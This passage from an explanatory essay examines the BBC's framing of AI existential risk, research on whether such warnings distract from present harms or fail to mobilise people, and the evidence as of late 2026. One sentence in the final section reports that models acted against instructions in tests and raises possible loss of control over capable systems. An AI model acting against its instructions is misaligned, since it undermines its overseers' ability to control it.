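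So the BBC's opening probably didn't make its readers indifferent to present harms. But Hoes and Gilardi measured individual opinions after a brief exposure, and Narayanan and Kapoor also worried about resources and policy. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), however, questions whether existential warnings caused the hype and investment that critics blame on them, since ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the warnings.

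Existential warnings may also be a poor way to prompt action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential. The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations and take existential risk seriously, so they had little reason to want this result. If it holds for news stories, the BBC opened with the risk least likely to prompt its readers to act.

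### The label in late 2026

The evidence on jobs is less speculative than it was in March 2023 because companies have since attributed some layoffs to AI, though they might have made those cuts anyway. Those layoffs don't show AI's net effect on employment or whether machines could eventually do all jobs. Researchers have also seen models act against instructions in tests, so keeping an AI system within its limits is already a practical problem for developers. Such tests don't settle whether people could lose control of a far more capable system, let alone of civilisation. Experts still disagree about what to worry about most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, 22.1% put disinformation and influence among their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.
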